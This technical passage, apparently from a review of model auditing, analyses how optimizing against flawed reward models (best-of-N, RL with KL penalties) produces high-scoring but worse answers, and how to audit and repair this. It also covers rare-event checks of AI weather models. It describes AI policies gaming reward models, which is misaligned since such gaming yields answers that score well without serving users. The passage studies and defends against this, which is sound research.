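A reward model that is more accurate overall delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with very heavy-tailed errors, Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. The best N rose from 12 to 32, but quality still fell at larger N. They also prove that mixing in even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually brings quality back to the average as N grows. Good results up to N = 100 therefore don't guarantee good results at N = 10,000.

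Gaussian errors are no longer safe if their size depends on quality. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. An answer that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being good, while one that scores 5 has only a 1.5% chance. Most extreme scores come from bad answers because their errors vary more, even though their average score is lower.

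Best-of-N can then do worse than picking an answer at random. In the simulations of this case, quality fell within 512 draws at four of six levels of correlation. One of the failing reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs but unreliable at its highest scores.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Reinforcement learning can change a policy much more than best-of-N does. To limit the change, training usually includes a penalty based on the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help if the reward has a heavy tail.

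Suppose typical scores are near zero and one answer in a million scores above 1,000. If the new policy produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.08. If one answer in a trillion scores above a million, producing such an answer once in 100,000 times gives the same 10-point gain with a divergence of about 0.00015. When the high scores come from errors, the answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

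This can't happen when scores are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, scores above 1,000 are so improbable that getting them 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

The negative theorem proves that bad policies with high scores and little divergence exist, not that training will find them. The positive theorem assumes that error is independent of quality, which is probably false for reward models. In one counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the errors are also normal, but only answers of middling quality have any error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet as selection demands ever higher scores, the expected quality of the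 selected answers returns to the average. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that a dependence between error and quality explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, which limits the damage in one respect. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% would take about 10,000 draws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a more general limit in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They assume that the probability of a score above t is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The average selected score then grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ). Going from N = 16 to N = 256 doubles log N, which multiplies this term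 by 1.4 for a normal tail (θ = 2) and by 4 for a heavy tail with θ = 1/2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under these conditions. But their bound limits the reward model's score, not the quality of the answer. Independent errors with θ = 1/2 satisfy their condition and also count as heavy-tailed in Gui and colleagues' analysis. With such errors, the score rises slowly as N grows, as the bound requires, while quality returns to the average.

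One proposal for reinforcement learning replaces the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The test used a reward model whose scores had been made heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. With the KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while with the Rényi penalty it usually rose and levelled off. A stronger reward model measured quality, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred the answers. Transforming the scores this way wouldn't have affected best-of-N, because it keeps them in the same order.

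### An audit of the top ranks

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, so Gui and colleagues measure quality at the top of the ranking directly. Their tail statistic is the average quality of the highest-scoring answers to a prompt, minus the average quality of all answers to that prompt. If it is negative, the highest-scoring answers are worse, on average, than answers picked at random.

Gui and colleagues applied the statistic to the checkable problems in Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. Each prompt has 32 answers, which come from four language models. Gui and colleagues scored these answers with 13 reward models on five tasks, which gave 65 combinations of reward model and task. The statistic compared the top four answers with all 32.

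They split the prompts for each task into two halves. If the statistic was negative on one half, they used that half to choose the best N from eight values between 1 and 32, then measured the benefit of this cap on the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

The statistic was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

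| Reward model | Pairs of right and wrong programs ranked correctly | Top four minus average | Best N | Loss of accuracy from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
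| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

For the last four, any selection made the programs worse on average. The gains from a cap were not statistically significant for Skywork and the smaller InternLM2 model after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. To check the method, they also tried a crude scoring rule based on length, and its tail statistic was negative on all five tasks.

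The wrong programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had a written description of the function. These differences may not have caused the high scores. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's tail statistic was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, so a reward model that is safe with one policy may fail with another.

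The table also shows why the audit had little advantage over ordinary accuracy here. All six reward models ranked pairs of programs about as well as a coin flip or worse, so measuring accuracy would also have revealed a problem. Gui and colleagues tested how well each measure identified the cases in which a cap clearly helped on the other half of the data. They scored each measure by the probability that it rated a random case of this kind as riskier than a random other case. The tail statistic scored 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, but with only nine such cases among 130 halves, the comparison is imprecise and the difference could easily be due to chance. Unlike accuracy, the tail statistic also indicates which values of N are at risk.

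The statistic can also miss a fault that affects only part of the group it averages over. In the earlier example where quality rises to 0.8 and then drops to 0.2, the top four of 32 answers would still be about 13 points better than average. The audit would therefore leave N at 32, where quality is 0.62, even though quality is 0.71 at N = 8. An auditor should plot quality against N as well as computing the statistic. To check selection from 256 answers, they need at least 256 answers per prompt.

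In a controlled experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, a Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each problem. Four reward models scored the answers with or without the question. Only Tulu 3 8B without the question clearly failed. Its accuracy was highest at N = 4 and 6.0 points lower at N = 256, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8 points. Its highest-scoring 1% of answers were 5.4 points better than average with the question and 3.1 points worse than average without it.

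The failing version left out the question and also presented the answer as the user's message. This change in format may have caused much of the failure. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with the words "Question omitted", the clear failure disappeared, and the top 1% were again 4.9 points better than average. An auditor should therefore score answers in exactly the format the developer will use.

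The audit requires a quality label for every answer. Tests can provide these labels for programs, and answer keys can provide them for mathematics, but people would have to judge dozens of answers per prompt for essays or advice. The programs in the audit came from language models released in 2024, so the rate of six failures in 65 may not hold for current systems.

### Judging the tail without labels

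Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, avoid the need for labels by looking only at the scores. Their method scales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimates the shape of the upper tail separately for each prompt. It uses the Hill estimator,

κ = (1/K) Σ log[(1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍i₎)],

where r₍i₎ is the i-th highest score and the sum runs over the top K. If the top three scores are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.92 and the fourth is 0.90, κ is about 0.48. A large κ means that many answers lie close to the maximum score, which is what Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail.

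The estimate then determines how the method weights each answer. When κ is small, the weights are an exponential function of the score, which strongly favours the highest-scoring answer. When κ is large, they approach a linear function of the score, which makes the choice more cautious. The switch between the two is centred on a chosen value of κ, which the main experiments set to the median across prompts. Half of the prompts therefore always get the more cautious weighting, even if the reward model is reliable on them.

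Hsu and colleagues tried values of N up to 1,024 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As N grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-N, while a fixed cautious rule stopped improving early. Their adaptive method reached a higher peak than the cautious rule and avoided the later decline. They warn that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and can mislead if the scores form several clusters.

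You can't tell from the shape of the score distribution whether the top answers are good, because accurate and inaccurate reward models can produce the same distribution. For example, Starling 7B's scores looked approximately normal on text from a Llama model in tests by Kwa and colleagues, yet it was one of the two worst reward models on the programming problems. Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a cap would help, and the predictions scored 0.355, which is worse than guessing. However, the spread is a simpler measure than the Hill estimate, and they lacked the data to test Best-of-Tails itself.

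### When a few answers decide an estimate

An auditor can use labelled answers from the current policy to estimate the quality of a policy that doesn't exist yet. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the auditor weights each labelled answer by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and takes the weighted average of quality. But the estimate may depend almost entirely on a few answers with very high scores.

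Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, provide a diagnostic for this problem, which they developed for Bayesian computation. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest weights. With 1,000 answers, it uses about the top 95. Its shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is:

- Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance, and ordinary weighted averages settle down as the sample grows.
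- Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the variance is infinite, but the estimate is still usable if the analyst replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted distribution.
- Above 0.7, the estimate and its stated error are unreliable at practical sample sizes.
- At 1 or more, even the average weight is infinite.

For a reward model, k depends on how hard the developer plans to optimise. Suppose the number of answers above a given score falls by a factor of e for every 0.3 points. The weights e^(r/β) then have k = 0.3/β, which is 0.6 for β = 0.5 and 0.75 for β = 0.4. The same labelled answers can support an estimate for the policy with β = 0.5 but not for the one with β = 0.4, for which the auditor would need new answers from a policy closer to it.

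A low k is not evidence that the reward model is good. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) makes the same point about statistical models, which can predict new data badly even when every k value is below 0.7. The diagnostic also uses only the answers in the sample, so it can miss an overrated answer that the current policy has not yet written.

### Searching for the extreme scores

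An auditor can search for such answers instead of waiting for the policy to write them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched all the answers that are one token long. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols from which a language model builds text. As in their later study of inherited biases, they asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, but here they scored every token in the vocabularies of ten leading reward models, about 128,000 tokens for the Llama-based models and about 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones.

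One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores, around 4 points, to variants of "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". It gave its lowest, below −9, to words such as "killers", "massacres" and "ransomware", but also to "pathologist" and to words for groups of people, including "blacks". The researchers suggest that the low scores for such groups may be a side effect of training against harmful answers. A test set of ordinary answers would probably not reveal these low scores, because few people would answer the question with these words.

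The rankings differed widely between reward models, even between some from the same developer. The models also tended to overrate common tokens. Their scores distinguished more finely among the best answers than among the worst, but with a negative prompt, the models became more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones. An auditor should therefore repeat the search with several wordings of the prompt.

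An exhaustive search has no sampling error, but it is practical only for very short answers. The Gemma vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token combinations. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method that repeatedly swaps tokens to change the score. This method can miss the true extremes.

An extreme score matters less if the policy would almost never produce the answer. Kwa and colleagues ran a similar search on Starling 7B and found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But a Llama model was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from that model. The average score would rise by only 0.02. An auditor who finds an overrated answer should also calculate its probability under the policy, since that determines how much optimisation it would take to make the answer common.

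## Rare and extreme events in a world model

An auditor can find a reward model's highest scores by sampling more answers and sorting them by score. Rare events in a world model are harder to check, because the recordings may contain only a few of them or none at all.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose a world model has passed n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

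(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because −log 0.05 is very close to 3. A thousand clean tests therefore put the failure rate below 0.3%, and it takes about three million to put it below one in a million. If one of the tests fails, the auditor needs about 4.7 million.

Ten thousand predictions for neighbouring places during one heatwave are not independent, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single test. The bound also holds only for conditions like those tested, so three million clean runs on dry floors give no bound for wet floors. A model's 95% intervals can contain 95% of outcomes and still miss every storm, so good coverage at ordinary horizons doesn't show that the model predicts rare events well.

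Among learned world models, AI weather models have the best-measured performance on extreme events. They are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network can predict storms stronger than any it has seen. They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

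- all the data
- the data without any sample in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- the data without an equal number of random samples, but with the strong storms kept
- two versions without the strong storms of one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each forecast started from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere.

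The networks whose training data included strong storms from every region predicted the fall in pressure fairly well, though they underestimated it. Networks trained without any strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When these networks started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and storm tracks, so an auditor who looked only at ordinary scores would not have noticed the fault.

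Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in the training data but didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help, since networks trained without strong storms in one basin still predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the training data contain a similar event anywhere, not just in the same place.

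Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to have the same limitation, but they tested only FourCastNet and only tropical cyclones.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for real events beyond the training data instead of removing events from it. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed was outside the ERA5 range for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

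Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. The AI models mostly had lower errors over the whole year, but HRES had lower errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. They concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

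Even a perfect forecast would show part of this pattern. Models trained to minimise squared error learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38 °C. The temperature exceeds the record on 16% of such days and averages about 41 °C on those days, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, it looks almost 5 degrees too low.

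A forecaster who always predicted 41 °C would do better on the record days and worse overall, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran further checks, including one limited to cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a team that includes the lead author of the earlier study, then scored one set of forecasts for 2022 in several ways. Their error rates for heat translate into these counts for every 100 records that occurred:

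| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES generally had the lowest error when the researchers scored only the records that occurred, because this left out its 99 false alarms. On a measure that includes them, HRES did much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. However, this second measure penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far from the threshold on opposite sides. That weighting would be a poor choice for evacuation warnings if a missed storm does more harm than an unnecessary alarm.

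Biegert and colleagues also separated how much information the forecasts contain from how well the sizes and frequencies they predict match reality. The models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts and found that those from AI models were the most informative in most settings. The correction used the same data as the evaluation, so forecasts of future storms might not improve as much.

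### Ensembles and 178 cyclones

An ensemble forecast gives many possible outcomes instead of one, so it can include a record even when its average does not. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI ensembles with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of IFS-ENS, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2.

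In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. In forecasts two days ahead, all four beat IFS-ENS on heat and cold records, by 18% to 41% on a score that counts both misses and false alarms. Three also did better on wind, while GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, did 29% worse.

For heat, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record was set. When a record was set, its error was 3% higher than IFS-ENS's, which seems to conflict with the results of Wessel and colleagues. The reference data may explain some of the difference. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5, whereas Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analyses, which were also used to fine-tune and initialize WeatherNext 2. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran a comparison like Zhang's on a coarser grid, changing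 the reference data reversed the ranking for temperature records, but HRES still had the lower error on the wind records that occurred.

Evidence is scarcest for the most extreme events. When Van Velthoven and colleagues applied their highest heat threshold, only 28 combinations of place and time remained, and some may belong to the same heatwave.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested GenCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. They ran 15-day forecasts with about 50 ensemble members each and measured how much probability each ensemble placed near the storm's observed position.

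| Storms | AI model | Share of scored storms with a better track score than IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 (106 scored) | GenCast | 68% |
| 2021–2023 (106 scored) | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 2025 (41 scored) | GenCast, operational version | 78% |
| 2025 (41 scored) | FGN | about 90% |

FGN also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than IFS-ENS did. But both operational AI models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. Wind and pressure still varied together realistically, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 in the reference data. The test included only storms that formed, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

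The weak winds may reflect the training data more than a limit of AI models, since ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. Its forecasts of track, intensity and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 had an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models.

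These studies seem to disagree largely because they tested different kinds of events. Sun and colleagues tested storms stronger than any tropical storm in the training data. The models in the October study had trained on decades of data that included strong storms, so most of the 178 cyclones were probably no stronger than storms in their training data. Weather that sets a local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, which may be an example.

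Better track scores are weak evidence that a model can predict cyclones of unprecedented strength, because a cyclone's track depends largely on large-scale winds that are not rare. Even a FourCastNet trained without strong storms predicted tracks well. None of the 2026 evaluations removed strong storms from the training data, so they don't show whether newer ensembles would pass Sun's test.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

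If an event is too rare to appear in a practical number of runs, an auditor can simulate the path to it in stages. The auditor chooses intermediate levels that every path to the event must cross, starts many runs, and saves the state of each run that reaches the first level. The auditor then starts new runs from the saved states, records the share that reach the next level before returning to the start, and repeats this for each level. The product of these shares is the probability of completing the path from the first level.

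Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and is reached through four successive stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Estimating the event's probability to within about 20% by direct simulation takes about 250,000 runs, of which about 25 produce the event. Estimating each stage separately and multiplying the results takes about 900 independent runs per stage, or 3,600 in total.

In *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the AI weather model SDL-WXFormer. They started from 98 real atmospheric states from the 2022 Atlantic hurricane season and estimated how often the model would produce a cyclone with a pressure of 975 hPa. They first counted how many times per simulated day pressure fell to 1,000 hPa, then ran four stages.

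| Starting state | Falls to 1,000 hPa per day | Reach 987.2 hPa | Reach 984.7 hPa | Reach 981.2 hPa | Reach 975 hPa | Cyclones per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hurricane Fiona | 0.100 | 73% | 91% | 91% | 28% | 0.0166 |
| Before Hurricane Ian | 0.125 | 66% | 89% | 30% | 10% | 0.0023 |

For Ian, the calculation is 0.125 × 0.66 × 0.89 × 0.30 × 0.10, or about one cyclone in 440 simulated days under those conditions. The stages also show which step is hardest to pass, which for Ian was the last, since only 10% of the runs started from 981.2 hPa reached 975 hPa.

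The method was 3 to 140 times as efficient as direct simulation, with the largest gains for the rarest cyclones. The method needs a model with some randomness, because a deterministic model would continue each saved state the same way every time.

On average, the staged estimates were 1.03 times the rates that Schreck and colleagues got by counting cyclones directly in the model's runs. They stress that this agreement confirms only the calculation. Both numbers estimate the model's own rate, so both would be too high if the model formed cyclones too easily.

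In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model on 100 years of weather simulated by PlaSim, a physics-based climate model that needs little enough computing to run 50,000 times for comparison. When they sampled week-long heatwaves from the AI model alone, it gave the wrong frequency even for those that recur on a timescale of decades.

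The AI model was still useful for deciding which PlaSim runs to copy and which to stop. With its guidance, 400 PlaSim runs gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. An inaccurate world model can therefore help find rare events if a better simulator supplies the probabilities. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether PlaSim's frequencies match the real climate.

A search can also produce an extreme event without estimating its probability. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the weather before Hurricane Fiona until the storm turned towards the US East Coast in a partly learned weather model, with a pressure of 919 hPa. None of 1,000 runs with random changes produced a similar storm. By the 3/n rule, the probability of such a storm under those random changes is below about 0.3%, but its probability in the real atmosphere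 is unknown.

### Extrapolating from the highest values

Another approach is to extrapolate from the highest test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for harmful outputs. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability p that the language model produces the harmful output, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.

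Suppose the most susceptible query in 100 has log p = −20 and the most susceptible in 1,000 has log p = −10, a probability of about 0.005%. If the straight-line trend holds, log p halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The most susceptible query in a million would then have log p = −1.25, a probability of 29%. A behaviour that almost never appears in testing could therefore appear readily after release.

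The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test data. Extreme value theory supports this for a broad class of distributions, those whose highest values follow the Gumbel distribution, but ten scores from a small test may not be far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. The paper warns that the test set may be too small to capture the tail. If one query in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that nearly always triggers the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it 99% of the time, and the fitted line will not reflect it. The slope is also uncertain with only ten points. If it were a third too steep or too shallow, the 29% in the example should have been about 8% or 54%.

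Lancelin and colleagues tried a similar extrapolation on 400 PlaSim runs. The range of estimates included the correct frequencies, but for events expected about once in 10,000 years, the range was up to four times as wide as the one from their guided sampling. An auditor who extrapolates from a world model's own output also carries over the model's errors. FourCastNet trained without strong storms rarely predicted pressures below 980 hPa, so a curve fitted to its predictions would make Category 5 storms look far rarer than they are.

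## Repairing a model after a failed check

After a failed check, the auditor decides whether the discrepancy matters, looks for its cause and changes one thing. The auditor then has to rerun all the checks, including those the model passed before, because a repair can remove one fault and introduce another.

### Deciding whether the failure matters

Nearly every model fails some check, so the auditor has to judge each failure against the planned use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, published in July 2026, ties validation to how a world model is used, not to its type. Validation becomes necessary once the model's predictions control machinery, affect safety decisions or help justify a certificate that other people will trust. The deployer should then be able to say what the model must represent for this use, what real-world evidence shows that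 it does, where it stops being reliable, and who can halt the deployment.

Asking how a model will be used helps to sort failures, though it doesn't set a threshold for repair. Suppose a reward model's scores are all twice as far apart as people's choices justify. Best-of-N selection still picks the same answers. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Gelman and colleagues cite a similar case from statistics, in which the choice of transformation hardly changed the estimated median but greatly changed the estimated mean. An auditor who dismisses a failure should therefore record how they assumed the model would be used.

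### Finding the source

A failed check may be due to a fault in the data, the form of the model, the training or the check itself. Gelman and colleagues recommend reproducing the problem in a simpler model. In one example, they simulated a planet's orbit and tried to recover the settings they had used, but separate runs of the fitting program gave different answers. They then fixed everything except the strength of gravity. Eight runs took between 2 and 2,000 seconds and still ended at different values.

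With only one unknown left, it was possible to plot how well each of its values fitted the data. The plot had small false peaks, where a planet on the wrong orbit happened to pass near some of the observed positions. Runs that started at plausible values avoided these peaks. The fault was in the computation, not in the data or the equations.

An auditor can separate the possible causes in a neural network with similar experiments:

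- Run the check on a system with a known answer. A wrong verdict there means that the check is faulty.
- Train the same kind of network directly on the correct outputs. If it can't reproduce them, its form is too limited.
- Retrain the network from other random starting values. A fault that changes from run to run probably comes from training.

### False claims about risk

In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (July 2026), Prasad used all three experiments to audit distributional reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way learns a distribution of returns (total future rewards) for each action, instead of only the average. A cautious user could compare the distributions and choose the safer action.

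The audit looks for states in which the network predicts a risk trade-off between its two best actions. Suppose one action always returns 5 points and the other returns 3 or 7 with equal probability. The averages are equal, but a cautious user would prefer the first. If the second action returned 6 or 8 instead, everyone would prefer it. The audit takes the average gap between matching quantiles and subtracts the gap between the means. This gives 2 − 0 = 2 in the first case and 2 − 2 = 0 in the second.

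To test each claim, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies of the state and played 2,000 continuations after each action. The first two versions of the audit were wrong. In the first, copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so every continuation was identical and all the claimed risk looked false. The second used a small fixed threshold and wrongly confirmed two thirds of the claims from noise, because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. The final version compared each difference with the amount expected from noise alone. In a corridor game with gambles of known size, it confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and the other four contained no gamble.

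Prasad then audited 33 agents, trained with three algorithms on three small Atari-style games. The audit refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest 2% of claims, depending on the game and algorithm. It confirmed none of the claims in 1,617 states. For one algorithm, the audit refuted 79% of the strongest claims. It refuted 81% after Prasad shuffled that algorithm's claims among the states at random, so the networks had placed their strongest claims no better than chance.

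The corridor game had passed the check, and networks trained directly on the true distributions could reproduce them. The false claims also differed between random seeds. Prasad concludes that the false claims come from the training process, in which each network learns partly from its own changing predictions.

None of three repairs made the claims usable:

- Prasad trained agents to maximise the average of their worst 25% of outcomes. The audit still refuted 88% to 98% of the strongest claims and confirmed none.
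- Averaging an ensemble of five networks reduced the refuted share from 95%, 100% and 95% in the three games to 81%, 98% and 57%. The audit confirmed eight claims, all in one game.
- Recalibration rescaled the claims to match the true trade-offs in one set of states, then applied the same rescaling to others. In the corridor game, this kept 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs. In the three Atari-style games, the only rescaling that reduced refutations shrank the strongest claims to between 12% and 22% of their size, and the model no longer asserted any real trade-off.

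The recalibrated model passed the check because it predicted no trade-offs. That may be close to the truth in games where the audit could confirm almost none, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know which action is safer. Prasad infers that the original networks contained no usable information about risk, which seems too strong for Breakout. In 27 of the most strongly flagged states in that game, one algorithm's networks picked the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing by average return. In Seaquest, the same method did worse than choosing by average return, at 34% against 63%, and Prasad found nothing a user could check to predict which result to expect. The audit didn't cover world models, so it supports a way of testing them more than any conclusion about them.

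### Removing a known bias

Repairs of reward models have had more success. Fein and colleagues, who had measured biases in five reward models, tried to remove some of them without retraining. For length, they averaged a model's final internal state over padded right answers and subtracted the average over concise ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then replaced the internal state h of every new answer with

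h′ = h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p before the output layer computes a score.

Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests and from 0.076 to 0.007 on school mathematics. The accuracy of best-of-64 selection in mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had decided to tolerate a loss of five points on RewardBench 2, which is generous because only about five points separate the benchmark's top five models.

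In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the old DeBERTa model improved by 3.6 points on mathematics after the repair, and none of the four recent models changed by more than 0.2. The repair therefore made the recent models' scores less dependent on length without making their selections more accurate.

Other biases were harder to remove. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. A correction for stated confidence also needed a different strength for each model. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

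He and colleagues retrained reward models to resist the biases their explainer had flagged. They kept the answer people had chosen, rewrote the rejected one to include a suspected bias, such as padding, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer anyway. For comparison, they trained copies on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench measures resistance to superficial tricks, and JudgeBench measures general ability.

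| Reward model | RewardHackBench before | After ordinary data | After targeted data | JudgeBench before | JudgeBench after targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain on RewardHackBench, so without this comparison the researchers would have overestimated the effect of the targeted data. On a second bias benchmark, targeted data beat ordinary data by 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points. The Skywork model's score for resisting sycophantic answers also fell slightly, from 79.5 to 77.1. The researchers judged the repairs by benchmark scores, which don't show how a policy trained with the repaired models would behave.

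### When a repair moves the problem

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to a policy when a developer removes one bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, using scores from a Skywork reward model minus λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran four random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
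|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
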